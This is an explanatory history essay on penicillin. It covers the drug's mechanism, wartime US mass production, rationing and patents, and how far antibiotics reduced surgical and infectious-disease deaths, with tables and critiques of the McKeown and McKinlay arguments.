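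Certain enzymes link the strands of the bacterial cell wall. They recognise two identical amino acids at the end of a short chain and join that chain to its neighbour. Penicillin resembles this pair, so the enzyme binds to the drug instead. The drug's beta-lactam ring, a strained ring of four atoms, then opens and bonds to the enzyme, which can no longer work. The bacterium keeps cutting its wall but cannot repair it, and eventually water bursts the cell.

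Human cells lack this wall and the enzymes that build it, so doctors can give penicillin in doses far above what bacteria can survive. Its main danger to patients is allergy. The drug does little to bacteria that are not growing, because they are not rebuilding their walls. Many gut bacteria also have an outer membrane that keeps penicillin away from the wall, so the drug was less useful to abdominal surgeons.

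### From bottles to tanks

Fleming had observed that his mould needed oxygen to grow. In still broth it therefore formed a mat on the surface, and the amount of penicillin depended on the area of the mat. To double production, the Oxford group had to double the number of vessels, and they were already harvesting hundreds, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Making Yellow Magic*. British drug companies, stretched by the war and exposed to bombing, could not take on large-scale production.

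In the summer of 1941 the Rockefeller Foundation arranged for Florey and Heatley to visit the United States. Thom directed them to the Department of Agriculture's Northern Regional Research Laboratory in Peoria, Illinois (Hektoen International, 2024). The choice was fortunate because the laboratory already worked on fermentation and was looking for new uses for surplus corn. American industry also had relevant experience. *Antibiotic Resistance and the Biology of History* notes that Pfizer had been making citric acid with a mould since 1919, after the First World War interrupted exports of Italian citrus fruit.

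The scientists in Peoria made the first large gain by changing the broth. They added corn steep liquor, the nutrient-rich water left over from soaking corn to make starch, and production rose about tenfold. They also fed the mould lactose, a milk sugar.

At first all penicillin came from descendants of Fleming's original culture. Scientists then searched worldwide for a better mould, and the most productive strain turned up in 1943 on a mouldy cantaloupe from a Peoria market. Most accounts credit the laboratory worker Mary Hunt with finding it, but a 1976 newspaper report reprinted in Click Americana's *How penicillin was discovered* credits an unknown housewife. The strain belonged to a different species, *Penicillium chrysogenum*, and yielded the most penicillin after scientists improved it in the laboratory and grew it submerged in the broth.

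Deep-tank fermentation, in which the mould grows beneath the surface, removed the limit the Oxford group had faced. Manufacturers pumped sterile air through a stirred tank so that the mould could grow throughout the liquid, and output then depended on the tank's volume. They had to keep out stray bacteria, because some destroy penicillin and could ruin a whole batch. Time's *Science*, a 1944 news report, says tanks cut the shortest growth cycle from six days to three and helped lower the price by nearly 85%. The largest tanks held 10,000 gallons, about as much as 38,000 one-litre flasks. The Bangladesh Post's *Penicillin, WWII and commercial production* says yields rose from under 1% in flasks to 80–90% in tanks.

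Penicillin also became purer. Henry Welch, who ran the FDA's antibiotics division, reported in 1956 that early American penicillin contained 100 to 200 units per milligram, which makes it 6–12% pure. By 1945 the usual product was about 70% pure (Welch, in *Certification of Antibiotics*).

### How much the United States produced

The weights below are Welch's official figures. The figures in units come from later histories, which differ slightly, and the prices come from several sources.

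| Year | Weight | Units | Price per 100,000 units |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1943 | 29 lb | 21 billion | up to $20 |
| 1944 | 3,200 lb | 1,633–1,663 billion | about $3.50 in mid-year |
| 1945 | 14,000 lb | about 7,000 billion | under $1 |
| 1949 | – | 133,229 billion | under 10 cents |
| 1951 | 636,000 lb | – | roughly 3–5 cents |

The 1951 price is calculated from Welch's figure of $137 million for the year's output, and its range allows for differences in potency. The 29 pounds for 1943 must also be close to a weight of pure drug, although Welch calls it crude. He values that year's output at about $3 million. Even at $20 per 100,000 units, that would buy 15 billion units, far more than 29 pounds of the weak early product could have contained.

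Histories of penicillin often put US production in June 1945 at 646 billion units, but they disagree on whether this was a monthly or a yearly rate. Historydraft's *Over 646 billion units per year were being produced* gives it as a yearly rate, which cannot be right because production in 1944 was already more than twice as high. *The World War II Crisis Innovation Model* (Gross and Sampat, 2022) gives nearly 650 billion units for June 1945 alone. Welch's official weight of 14,000 pounds confirms this, since at 1,200 units per milligram it comes to about 7.6 trillion units, or 635 billion a month over a year.

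The same paper dates a monthly output of 425 million units to December 1943, which is probably about six months too late. According to Time, manufacturers made 100 billion units in May 1944, 250 times as much as a year earlier, which puts production in May 1943 at 400 million. Output therefore grew about 1,500-fold in the two years to June 1945.

### How the government organised production

Companies made the penicillin, mostly with their own money, and federal agencies removed obstacles to production. The Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD), set up in June 1941 under the engineer Vannevar Bush, directed civilian research for the war. The pharmacologist A. N. Richards led its Committee on Medical Research (CMR) and promised Florey that he would do everything possible to speed up production.

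In late 1941 the CMR brought together Merck, Squibb, Pfizer and Lederle. Gross and Sampat say the companies were reluctant because they would have to pay for new production methods without knowing whether these would work. Sharing know-how with competitors also risked antitrust prosecution. The CMR showed them evidence that penicillin worked, passed technical information between them and negotiated antitrust waivers. Ten days after the attack on Pearl Harbor, several company heads agreed to pool their efforts, according to MIT Technology Review. The companies still wanted to protect their own methods, however, while Peoria's scientists wanted to publish their findings.

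The War Production Board, which allocated scarce materials and equipment among industries, took charge of the expansion. It corresponded with 175 possible producers and chose about 20 for their experience and the quality of their staff. It found them equipment, for which they sometimes had to compete with the atomic bomb project, and gave them technical advice and some funding. Another federal agency, the Defense Plant Corporation, helped with construction. The government also let companies write off the cost of new plants quickly (Costello 1966, table in *Patents in the Antibiotic Industry*).

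The companies hardly had to worry about finding buyers. In the spring of 1943 the Army decided to buy 150 million units a week, according to HistoryNet, more than the whole country was then producing. In 1944 the Army took 85% of output. But some companies worried about the government's other penicillin project, an attempt to make the drug chemically. If it had succeeded, their fermentation plants might have become worthless, and this fear reportedly slowed investment.

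The CMR had at first considered chemical synthesis the more likely route to mass production. It enlisted nine companies, two universities and the Department of Agriculture, and some of the scientists promised results within months. They failed, partly because the beta-lactam ring was difficult to build and partly because they had too little penicillin to study. X-ray crystallography settled penicillin's structure only in 1945, and the chemist John Sheehan first synthesised the drug in 1957. Pursuing both routes was sensible when nobody knew which would work, even though one discouraged investment in the other. Chemists later used knowledge from the failed project to make modified penicillins.

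### Rationing

On 14 March 1942 doctors treated the first American patient with American-made penicillin, for a streptococcal blood infection. Mailer and Mason report that this one successful treatment used half the country's supply. In June there was enough for ten patients.

The companies agreed to let the CMR organise clinical testing. A National Research Council committee under the Boston physician Chester Keefer distributed the drug free to selected hospitals, which sent back a detailed report on each of more than 10,000 patients. Scarcity thus helped researchers learn quickly which infections penicillin cured and at what dose. But the reports had no untreated comparison group, so they were much more useful for identifying dramatic cures than for measuring small benefits.

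Keefer also decided which civilians received the penicillin that the armed forces could spare. When relatives begged him for it, he told them to have the patient's doctor send a full account of the case. He then decided "on a medical, not an emotional basis", in the words of a press report quoted by the Bangladesh Post. From September 1943 the FDA tested every batch of penicillin for strength, sterility and toxicity, initially with six technicians and improvised equipment.

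As supplies grew in 1944, the War Production Board began distributing penicillin to civilians through about 2,000 hospitals, *Time* reported that summer. Demand still exceeded supply in the middle of the year because doctors kept finding new uses. In December the board issued four pages of guidance on when to use the drug, when not to and how much to give (Keefer, 1944, *Penicillin, indications, contra-indications, mode of administration and dosage for penicillin*).

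On 15 March 1945 the government lifted its restrictions on penicillin, and ordinary pharmacies began to sell it. The government had rationed the drug because it was scarce, and stopped once there was enough. After that, no central body decided which patients should receive penicillin, though Fleming warned that same year that underdosing would breed resistant bacteria.

### Patents

No one held a patent on penicillin itself, only on ways of producing it, according to *Reinventing the antimicrobial pipeline in response to the global crisis*. Fleming had published his discovery, so no company could patent the substance and shut out its rivals.

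The OSRD used two standard patent clauses. One gave companies the first right to patent their inventions and let the government use those inventions free of charge for defence. Most engineering companies received this clause because they had refused contracts that left all patent decisions to the government. The other clause, normally used in medical contracts, gave the rights to the government. It caused little dispute because medical researchers disapproved of patenting, though the CMR made exceptions to attract particular companies. *Technology transfer, intellectual property, and the fight for the soul of WHO* describes the wartime penicillin policy as compulsory licensing in effect, since companies had to license their patents to the government. After the war, the participating companies divided the patent rights among themselves, and the American and British governments kept free licences.

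Costello finds that patents had little influence on the early penicillin market, which was highly competitive. He contrasts it with the market for broad-spectrum antibiotics in the late 1940s and 1950s. These drugs, such as the tetracyclines, act against many kinds of bacteria, and their makers used patents on the drugs themselves to keep competitors out. Welch's figures for 1954 suggest that this had a large effect on prices. A usual daily dose of a broad-spectrum drug was worth about 75 cents at the factory, compared with 3 to 5 cents for penicillin. Production costs may explain some of the difference, but probably not most of it.

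Access to strains, equipment and expertise limited penicillin production, as did patents. During the war, German officials asked the Pasteur Institute in Paris for Fleming's strain and received one that made no penicillin, according to *What's in a Name*. Fleming had, however, sent cultures to Germany in the 1930s. In mid-1944 the United States was making 95% of the world's penicillin because it had the tanks and people who knew how to run them.

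### The wartime research system

Penicillin was the most famous success of a much larger medical programme run by the US Committee on Medical Research. In *The Therapeutic Consequences of the War*, Gross and Sampat (2025) collected the records of 590 of the committee's contracts, worth about $400 million in today's money. They call the programme's wartime results mixed. The malaria project, for example, examined more than 14,000 compounds but mainly showed that an existing drug was safe and effective. Chloroquine, which proved much better, came too late for the war.

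To measure the longer-term effects, the two economists sorted scientific papers from 1930 to 1970 by subject and compared the subjects that the CMR had funded with those it had not. Their basic equation is:

papers on a subject in a year = b × (1 if the CMR funded the subject, otherwise 0) + subject term + year term + error

The subject term accounts for some subjects always being larger than others, and the year term accounts for the general growth of science. The b estimated for each year shows how far funded subjects had pulled ahead of the rest since 1930.

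Subjects that had barely existed before the war, such as antibiotics and steroids, grew strongly after the US Committee on Medical Research (CMR) funded them, and the effect lasted into the 1960s. Annual papers on penicillin rose from none before the war to a wartime peak of 450, then settled at about 150. Established subjects mostly continued on their earlier path. In the 1950s and 1960s, more new medicines also appeared in the drug classes the CMR had worked on. Some of this growth would have happened anyway, since the CMR chose important subjects and penicillin had already cured patients in Oxford, so the comparison cannot fully isolate the effect of the funding.

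Gross and Sampat also write that wartime research "essentially solved" the military's problem of infectious disease. In the First World War, slightly more American servicemen died of disease than of injuries, while in the Second, only 7 died of disease for every 100 who died of injuries. The comparison overstates what research achieved, because the 1918 influenza pandemic greatly raised the earlier figure. Penicillin can explain only part of the rest of the decline, because the forces had little of it before late 1943 and already had sulfonamides and vaccines.

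The programme depended on earlier research by others. James Conant, one of the OSRD's leaders, believed that basic research should be done before a crisis. For penicillin, Fleming and the Oxford group had already done that work, and the remaining problem was largely production. Money and urgency were not enough to achieve synthesis, because chemists lacked the basic knowledge it required.

The CMR closed after the war. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) took over its remaining contracts and its practice of having outside experts judge proposals, but mainly funded basic research that scientists proposed themselves. The CMR had set priorities, organised trials and worked with manufacturers and the military to get a drug into use. Gross and Sampat note that the NIH and its parent department do not connect these stages in the same way, so developing and producing new antibiotics was left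 mainly to private companies.

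## What surgeons could do once they had antibiotics, 1943 to 1960

In 1943 military surgeons began to receive useful amounts of penicillin, and by 1945 civilian surgeons could get it too. Antibiotics saved many patients who had an infected wound or abdomen. They also made surgeons more willing to operate on the lung and other organs where infection had often killed patients after surgery. Some operations became rare because drugs could now cure infections that surgeons used to drain or cut out.

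Hospitals were also opening blood banks in these years, and anaesthetists were learning to take over a patient's breathing. A fall in deaths after 1943 is therefore not enough to show that antibiotics caused it.

### War wounds

The British Army began testing Oxford's penicillin on wounded soldiers in Cairo in July 1942. *Antibacterial Warfare* (Short, 2021) reports that doctors there gave it weeks after the injury, which proved far too late. An old wound often contains dead muscle or bone, which has no blood supply, so a drug in the bloodstream cannot reach the bacteria inside it. The Army moved its later tests to forward hospitals in North Africa, where Florey and the Oxford neurosurgeon Hugh Cairns worked in 1943. They sewed up wounds within days of the injury and ran penicillin into them through fine rubber tubes. Surgeons had previously left many such wounds open for weeks or months.

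In early 1943 the US Army tested penicillin at Bushnell General Hospital in Utah, which housed more than 200 men with orthopaedic war injuries. Most had open fractures with infected bone, and sulfonamides had not helped them. From June, Halloran General Hospital in New York treated another 200 soldiers. Bushnell's doctors did not run a controlled trial, but long-standing bone infections seldom clear up by themselves, so penicillin was probably a major reason for the good results. The Army then used both hospitals to train its doctors in penicillin treatment.

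Doctors took time to find the right dose of penicillin. After a fire at the Cocoanut Grove nightclub in Boston in November 1942, doctors gave 13 burned patients 5,000 units every four hours, or 30,000 a day. They also gave a sulfonamide, and Short notes that the low dose made it impossible to judge penicillin's effect. When the Australian Army tested the drug on 141 patients in 1944, its regimens included 200,000 units a day.

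The effect of antibiotics on deaths is hard to measure, and gas gangrene is an example. Soil bacteria that grow without oxygen multiply in dead muscle, where they produce gas and poisons that can kill within days. According to Short, 12–15% of the wounded in front-line hospitals died of infection in the First World War, most notably of gas gangrene, and the rate fell to 3% in the Second. The two figures may not be comparable, because the first covers all infections and the second seems to cover only gas gangrene. Penicillin was also too scarce for most of the Second World War to explain the whole difference.

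The share of battle casualties who died kept falling long after armies had plenty of penicillin. Short gives fatality rates of 19% for the Second World War, 15.8% for Vietnam and 9.4% for the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan. Faster evacuation and better treatment of blood loss are more likely than newer antibiotics to explain this later decline.

### Penicillin and the surgeon's knife

Edward Churchill, the Army consultant who had objected to surgeons relying on sulfonamides in North Africa, also objected to their relying on penicillin. Anderson, Kronstedt and colleagues (2023), in *Antibiotic Usage in the Management of Wartime Casualties*, single out his 1944 paper in the *Annals of Surgery* from the many wartime articles on treating the wounded. Some surgeons hoped that penicillin would let them postpone or avoid an operation, or at least remove less of the damaged tissue. Others thought it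 would let them operate more boldly and open up healthy tissue around the wound. Churchill disagreed with both groups. He wrote that plasma was not a substitute for whole blood, and "neither are sulfonamides and penicillin substitutes for the surgical excision of devitalized tissue".

Churchill's surgeons cut away the dead tissue, left the wound open and sewed it up some days later. He reported success in more than 95% of over 25,000 cases. That figure is for the whole routine, so it does not measure how much penicillin added, but Churchill thought the drug had a significant role alongside surgery.

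Australian surgeons in the South-West Pacific went further than Churchill. After cleaning a wound and cutting away damaged tissue, they dusted it with penicillin powder and closed it immediately. According to Short, penicillin made some operations safe, or possible at all, and allowed surgeons to fix broken bones mechanically with hardly any complications. These surgeons' experience strongly supports the drug, but they too cleaned the wound first.

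A comparison with the German army's death rates would not isolate the effect of penicillin. German doctors had no penicillin for injection until October 1944 and very little after that, but the two sides also differed in how they moved the wounded and how much blood they could give.

### Burst appendixes

A surgeon can remove a burst appendix and drain the pus, but bacteria remain on the lining of the abdomen. The inflamed bowel stops moving and fills with fluid. The patient may die of infection or of the loss of fluid and salt from the blood, and an antibiotic treats only the infection.

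Many gut bacteria survive penicillin. In 1943, Albert Schatz found streptomycin in a soil microbe in Selman Waksman's New Jersey laboratory. It worked against more of these bacteria, and American hospitals began to receive it in about 1946. The broad-spectrum drugs chlortetracycline and chloramphenicol followed in 1948 and 1949.

Deaths from appendicitis fell steeply even before the broad-spectrum drugs arrived. Slattery, Yannitelli and Hinton (1950), in *Acute Appendicitis*, report that the disease killed 14,113 Americans in 1939 and 5,285 in 1946, a fall of 63%. The three surgeons, who had studied twenty years of cases at a municipal hospital, found that their profession disagreed about why deaths had fallen. They grouped the explanations under four headings. The first was that public education had led people to seek treatment earlier.

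### Lungs and hearts

Surgeons removed parts of the lung before they had antibacterial drugs, but at first many patients died. In 1922 Howard Lilienthal of New York reported that more than 40% of his patients had died after he removed one infected lobe. In 1929 Harold Brunn of San Francisco lost one patient out of six. Brunn used suction after the operation to draw air and fluid out of the chest, so that the remaining lung could expand and leave no pocket where pus might collect. In 1933 Evarts Graham of St Louis removed an entire cancerous lung from a fellow doctor, who lived for almost thirty more years.

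These cases show that lung surgery was possible without antibiotics, at least for skilled surgeons with carefully chosen patients. Antibiotics mattered more when the lung was already infected, as in tuberculosis. Cutting through a tuberculous lung could spread the bacteria to healthy parts, or leave an infected hole in the airway that would not heal. With streptomycin to hold the infection back, surgeons removed tuberculous tissue far more often in the late 1940s and early 1950s.

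Early heart surgery is weaker evidence for the importance of antibiotics. Most heart operations are clean, and the main obstacles were bleeding and the brain's constant need for oxygen. In 1938 Robert Gross of Boston tied off an abnormal vessel near a child's heart, years before penicillin was available. During the war, the American surgeon Dwight Harken removed bullets and shell fragments lodged in or near the heart and great vessels from 134 soldiers without a death. He had penicillin, but he also had plenty of blood for transfusion and an anaesthetist who could keep the lungs inflated. To operate inside a heart that was not pumping, surgeons needed a machine to do its work, and John Gibbon of Philadelphia first used one successfully in 1953.

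Antibiotics probably encouraged heart surgeons, because a chest infection or an infected heart valve could kill a patient after a technically successful operation. The size of this effect is hard to measure. When an operation becomes safer, surgeons offer it to older and sicker patients, so the average death rate may hardly change even though each patient's chances have improved. Surgeons may also have attempted a new operation because they had antibiotics, or because they had blood for transfusion and better anaesthesia, and a list of first operations does not show which.

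### Operations that became rare

The mastoid, the bone behind the ear, contains small air spaces connected to the middle ear. Before antibacterial drugs, an ear infection often spread into these spaces, and pus could break through to the brain. Surgeons opened the bone and scraped out the infected spaces. In the late 1930s, roughly one in five hospital patients with an acute middle-ear infection needed this operation. Sulfonamides, and then penicillin, reduced this to about one in thirty ten years later.

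Tuberculosis surgeons also lost much of their work. Doctors had collapsed diseased lungs to rest them and close the cavities in them, by injecting air into the chest repeatedly for months or years. In a more drastic operation called thoracoplasty, surgeons removed parts of several ribs so that the chest wall sank in permanently. Streptomycin attacked the bacteria directly, but they often became resistant when patients took it alone. Combinations of drugs worked better, particularly after isoniazid became available in 1952. Doctors then largely stopped collapsing lungs. Surgeons also needed to cut out diseased tissue less often, although streptomycin had made that operation more common for a few years.

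The death rate from tuberculosis was falling quickly by then. In the United States it fell from 36.4 per 100,000 people in 1946 to 26.3 in 1949 (Centers for Disease Control and Prevention [CDC], *Death Rates from Selected Causes, by 10-Year Groups, Race, and Sex*). The age-adjusted rate fell from 25.5 in 1950 to 8.0 in 1959 (CDC, *Age-Adjusted Death Rates for Approximately 64 Selected Causes, by Race and Sex*). Trudeau Sanatorium in New York State, one of the best-known American hospitals for the disease, closed in 1954. Patients cured by drugs also avoided the risks of surgery, a benefit that surgeons' death rates do not measure.

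### What else made surgery safer

Blood transfusion had been possible for decades, but hospitals usually had to find a donor when a patient was already bleeding. Bernard Fantus opened a blood bank at Cook County Hospital in Chicago in 1937, and during the war new preservatives let doctors keep blood for up to about three weeks. Surgeons could then continue with operations in which the patient would previously have bled to death. The surgeon Edward Churchill pressed for early use of whole blood in the Mediterranean, where the US Army set up regional blood banks.

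Intravenous fluids also became safer. Saline infusions had often caused fevers, which the biochemist Florence Seibert traced in the 1920s to substances that bacteria had left in the distilled water. Manufacturers were selling reliable sterile solutions by the 1930s. At about the same time, Owen Wangensteen of Minnesota began emptying blocked or paralysed bowels by suction through a tube passed down the nose. Together, fluids and suction could keep a patient with peritonitis alive while the body fought the infection.

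Anaesthetists also made progress. When a surgeon opens the chest, air rushes in and the lung on that side collapses. From the 1930s anaesthetists increasingly put a tube into the windpipe and squeezed gas into the lungs from a bag, which kept the patient breathing with the chest open. Surgeons also need the abdominal muscles to be slack, and anaesthetists had relaxed them with dangerously large amounts of ether or a similar drug. In January 1942 Harold Griffith and Enid Johnson of Montreal gave curare, a plant poison that relaxes muscles, to a patient having an appendix removed.

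Muscle relaxants had their own dangers. Henry Beecher and Donald Todd studied almost 600,000 anaesthetics given at ten American hospitals between 1948 and 1952. They found about one anaesthetic death for every 370 patients given a relaxant, compared with one for every 2,100 other patients. Some of the gap may be because sicker patients received relaxants, but inexperience with the drugs probably contributed.

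Surgeons had also learned to operate on appendicitis early, before the appendix burst. The Chicago surgeon John B. Murphy argued forcefully for early operation long before the first sulfonamide. Hektoen International reports that, without antibacterial drugs, the death rate in his appendix operations fell from 11% in the first 100 to 2% in the last 100 of 2,000. The fall does not measure the benefit of early surgery alone, because Murphy presumably became more skilful and a growing share of his patients may have come to him with mild disease.

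### Appendicitis deaths and the arrival of the drugs

Appendicitis is a good test of the effect of antibiotics because it was common, often needed surgery and killed mainly through infection. The table combines rates from Time's *More Appendicitis* for the 1920s with official figures from the CDC. The 1939 rate is calculated from the number of deaths given by Slattery and colleagues. The figures from 1950 are adjusted for age, so they are not strictly comparable with the earlier ones.

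| Year | Deaths per 100,000, all ages | Deaths per 100,000, ages 5–14 | Drugs arriving in the United States |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1920 | 13.4 | – | – |
| 1929 | 15.2 | – | – |
| 1939 | about 10.8 | – | sulfonamides, in wide use since 1937 |
| 1940 | 9.9 | 8.0 | – |
| 1941 | 8.1 | 6.2 | – |
| 1942 | 6.2 | 4.9 | – |
| 1943 | 6.0 | 4.8 | penicillin, nearly all for the armed forces |
| 1944 | 5.9 | 4.4 | some penicillin for civilian hospitals |
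| 1945 | 5.1 | 3.6 | penicillin in pharmacies from March |
| 1946 | 3.8 | 2.1 | streptomycin |
| 1947 | 3.3 | 1.9 | – |
| 1948 | 2.9 | 1.6 | chlortetracycline |
| 1949 | 2.5 | 1.5 | chloramphenicol |
| 1950 | 2.5 | – | oxytetracycline |
| 1953 | 1.8 | – | tetracycline |
| 1959 | 1.3 | – | – |

About two-thirds of the fall between 1929 and 1959, measured in deaths per 100,000 people, came before pharmacies sold penicillin, so penicillin cannot have caused most of it. The proportional fall was larger in the later period, however. The rate fell by 61% from 1929 to 1944 and by 78% from 1944 to 1959.

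The fall before 1937 also had nothing to do with sulfonamides. Time reported, probably in the mid-1940s, that the rate had dropped to 5.2, a third of its 1929 level. The Metropolitan Life Insurance Company thought the main reason was that more people had learned not to take laxatives for stomach pain. A laxative makes the bowel contract, which can burst an inflamed appendix, and people who tried one first also reached a surgeon later. This explanation is plausible for the 1930s but less convincing after 1939, when the rate fell by more than 40% in three years, unless public habits suddenly changed much faster. Sulfonamides are a more plausible cause of that fall, though surgeons had already had them for two years by 1939.

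The rate then hardly moved between 1942 and 1944. The departure of many civilian doctors for the forces may have slowed progress. Another possible explanation is that millions of young men had gone overseas, where the official figures did not count their deaths, leaving an older population at home. But that would not explain why the rate also nearly levelled off among children aged 5 to 14.

Between 1944 and 1946, as civilians gained access to penicillin, the children's rate fell by more than half. This is the best evidence in the table for the drug. But military doctors were coming home in the same two years with experience of transfusion and abdominal wounds, which may also have lowered the rate. Streptomycin arrived too late to explain the drop in 1945, and penicillin is weak against gut bacteria, so it is unlikely to have caused the whole fall.

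National death rates also hide how each improvement worked. They combine several quantities:

deaths per 100,000 = cases per 100,000 × [share that burst × death rate when burst + share that did not burst × death rate when not burst]

Earlier diagnosis lowers the share of appendixes that burst. Antibiotics, fluids and suction mainly lower the death rate among patients whose appendix has burst. If burst appendixes cause nearly all the deaths, halving the share that burst would almost halve the death rate without any new drug. To separate these effects, researchers would need hospital records that show which appendixes had burst, when the surgeon operated and what drugs each patient received.

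Deaths from stomach and duodenal ulcers give some indication of how much better transfusion and anaesthesia contributed to the fall in appendicitis deaths. Surgeons also operated on ulcers that bled or perforated, so these patients should have benefited from both improvements. Among white Americans, according to CDC figures, appendicitis deaths fell by 71% between 1940 and 1948, but ulcer deaths fell by only 10%. Part of that gap is due to age, since old people were more likely to die of ulcers. At ages 35 to 44, appendicitis deaths fell by 78% and ulcer deaths by 45%.

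So general improvements in care may have helped younger adults a good deal, but something helped appendicitis patients much more. Antibacterial drugs are an obvious candidate and earlier diagnosis is another, but the comparison cannot distinguish between them. It is also imperfect because antibiotics helped patients with perforated ulcers too, and because changes in how many people had each disease would affect the rates.

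Access to care still mattered after the drugs became common. In 1950 the death rate from appendicitis was 2.3 among white Americans and 3.7 among all others, most of whom were Black. By 1959 the rates were 1.2 and 2.3, so the relative gap widened. Cheap antibiotics could not fully make up for reaching a surgeon late or having no good hospital nearby. Deaths continued to fall in later decades, and in 2020 the rate among adults aged 25 and over was 0.32 per 100,000, according to *Trends and Disparities in Appendicitis‐Related Mortality Across U.S. Demographics and Regions*.

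### Did antibiotics make surgery safe?

The American orthopaedic surgeon David Schneider gives one of the stronger accounts of what surgery owes to antibiotics in *Modern surgery wouldn't be possible without this one key drug*, though the headline goes further than his argument. He writes that sanitation and cleanliness had greatly reduced epidemics, but that doctors still had no answer to an infection in an individual patient. This is broadly right for the years before the sulfonamides, and it explains why penicillin was so valuable to surgeons, but it does not show that they could not operate without it.

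Schneider's main case dates from his time as a trainee, when a 78-year-old man came to his hospital with a fast-moving infection that was destroying the tissues of his arm. The team gave the man penicillin and other antibiotics, and the senior surgeon removed his arm, collarbone and shoulder blade in barely a dozen minutes. Schneider credits both surgery and penicillin with saving the man. He notes that this kind of infection often responds poorly to antibiotics in an emergency. Churchill had made a similar point about dead tissue in war wounds.

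Surgeons who worked before 1935 provide the best case that most of the improvement in surgical safety came from asepsis, before antibiotics. When Bennett of Texas wrote about hernia repair in 1905, it was already so safe that antibiotics could have prevented few deaths. The case is much weaker for a burst appendix, which still killed many patients in Buffalo in 1935 despite asepsis.

Antibiotics therefore probably made a large difference for infected patients who needed surgery, as did fluids, blood transfusions and earlier surgery. They were not what made clean operations, such as planned hernia repair, safe. Surgeons later came to rely on antibiotics to prevent infection as well, giving them before joint replacements and transplants.

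## How far antibiotics lowered deaths from infection

Only a small share of the people who died of infection were surgical patients. The three leading causes of death in the United States in 1900 were pneumonia, tuberculosis and diarrhoeal disease, according to CDC's *Achievements in Public Health, 1900-1999*, and surgeons could do little about most of these cases. National death rates are therefore a better guide than hospital records to how many lives antibiotics saved, although many other things also affected those rates.

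Armstrong, Conn and Pinner (1999), in *Trends in Infectious Disease Mortality in the United States*, calculated the American death rate from infectious disease from 1900 to 1996. The rate fell from 797 per 100,000 people in 1900 to 36 in 1980, apart from a spike during the influenza epidemic of 1918. It fell fastest between 1938 and 1952, by 8.2% a year. The average fall in the other years up to 1980 works out at just under 3% a year. The rate then rose to 63 by 1995, mainly because of AIDS, and was 59 in 1996.

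The steep fall began in 1938, just after sulfonamides came into wide use, and ended in 1952, the year isoniazid became available for tuberculosis. Over those 14 years the death rate dropped by about 70%. At 3% a year it would have dropped by about 35%, so by 1952 Americans were dying of infections at less than half the rate the slower trend would have produced. But a steady fall of 3% a year from 1900 would already have brought the rate down to about 250 per 100,000 by 1938. On that estimate, roughly 70% of the total fall in deaths per 100,000 between 1900 and 1980 came before the drugs. Much of the dispute over antibiotics arises because some researchers measure percentage changes and others measure shares of the total fall.

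### McKeown's argument

According to *The Contribution of Medical Care to Mortality Decline* (Mackenbach, 1996), the British physician Thomas McKeown calculated that infections accounted for 74% of the fall in mortality in England and Wales between about 1850 and 1971. He reasoned that medical treatment cannot have caused most of the fall, because doctors had no effective treatment for most infections until the 1930s and 1940s, when most of the decline had already happened. He allowed a few exceptions, such as smallpox vaccination and diphtheria antitoxin.

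McKeown then looked for the cause of the decline by elimination. Airborne infections such as tuberculosis had contributed most to it, and sewers and clean water could hardly have affected those. He doubted that microbes in general had become milder. That left rising living standards, above all better food. Mackenbach objects that McKeown had no direct evidence for the effect of food and judged it less strictly than the explanations he rejected. Sanitary reformers had also worked for less crowded houses and better-ventilated workplaces, which could have reduced airborne disease.

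Colgrove (2002) writes in *The McKeown thesis* that later research has largely discredited McKeown's conclusions. That is fair for his argument that better nutrition drove the fall in deaths, but his point that much of the fall came before antibiotics has held up far better.

McKinlay and McKinlay (1977), in *The Questionable Contribution of Medical Measures to the Decline of Mortality*, made a similar argument for the United States. The age-adjusted death rate from all causes fell from 17.5 per 1,000 in 1900 to 5.4 in 1973, and 92% of that fall came before 1950. The McKinlays took ten infectious diseases, found the year when an effective drug or vaccine for each came into general use, and measured how far deaths fell afterwards. The later fall appeared substantial for five of them (pneumonia, influenza, diphtheria, whooping cough and polio). They calculated that even if medical measures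 had caused all of the later fall in these five diseases, it would explain only 3.5% of the total decline in mortality since 1900. They considered this a reasonable upper limit for the contribution of all medical measures.

The McKinlays' limit of 3.5% is too low, partly because they left out tuberculosis, whose death rate they considered already negligible when the drugs arrived. Tuberculosis still killed 36 of every 100,000 Americans in 1946, about as many as all infectious diseases together in 1980. Crediting drugs with preventing all those deaths would add roughly three percentage points to the limit. The ten diseases they studied also excluded childbed fever, syphilis and appendicitis. But the 3.5% includes the effect of vaccines, and even twice that figure would be a small part of the decline.

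A physician's review of McKeown's book, *McKeown’s “The Role of Medicine” A Clinician’s Reaction*, also criticizes him for writing about tuberculosis treatment as if it consisted only of streptomycin, although isoniazid had replaced streptomycin as the first choice within four years. The reviewer agreed, however, that better living conditions had contributed to the long decline in tuberculosis.

### Did deaths fall faster once the drugs arrived?

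Mackenbach accepted that most of the decline came before antibiotics, but he also looked at its speed. In the Netherlands, deaths from infectious diseases fell by 4% a year from 1921 to 1939 and by 10% a year from 1947 to 1968. Deaths from other diseases fell by 1% a year before the war and stopped falling after it. Dutch figures on food and housing show no similar acceleration in living standards. Public health programmes may have helped against tuberculosis, since the country began pasteurising milk in 1940 and X-raying people for the disease in 1949. But deaths from tuberculosis fell much faster than new cases, which suggests that patients became more likely to survive.

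Mackenbach then estimated how much of the total decline in Dutch mortality since the late 1870s antibiotics could explain:

46% (share due to specific infections) × 14% (part of that after 1946) × 25–75% (part of that due to antibiotics) = 1.6–4.8%

If the pre-war trend had continued unchanged without the drugs, the last share would be about 60% and the result about 4%. This is close to the McKinlays' figure, even though Mackenbach thought antibiotics had a substantial effect. The result is small mainly because his calculation starts some seventy years before penicillin. The calculation also leaves out lives that sulfonamides saved before 1946. Adding surgery, care around birth and other treatment brought his estimate for medical care as a whole to between 4.7% and 18.5%.

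An earlier study of Sweden and Finland, Hemminki and Paakkulainen's *The effect of antibiotics on mortality from infectious diseases* (1976), reached a different conclusion about how fast deaths declined. In Sweden, they found that deaths from only three of 13 infections declined faster after the drugs arrived, and they concluded that antibiotics had not had the dramatic effect people credited them with. The table compares their Swedish findings with Mackenbach's Dutch figures.

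| Disease | Netherlands, yearly change in deaths, 1921–39 | Netherlands, 1947–68 | Faster decline in Sweden? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Syphilis | −1% | −9% | yes |
| Septicaemia | −6% | −4% | yes |
| Meningitis, other than meningococcal | −8% | −4% | yes |
| Scarlet fever | −3% | −13% | no |
| Erysipelas | −2% | −11% | no |
| Childbed fever | −1% | −11% | no |
| Tuberculosis | −6% | −16% | no |
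| Pneumonia | −4% | −5% | no |
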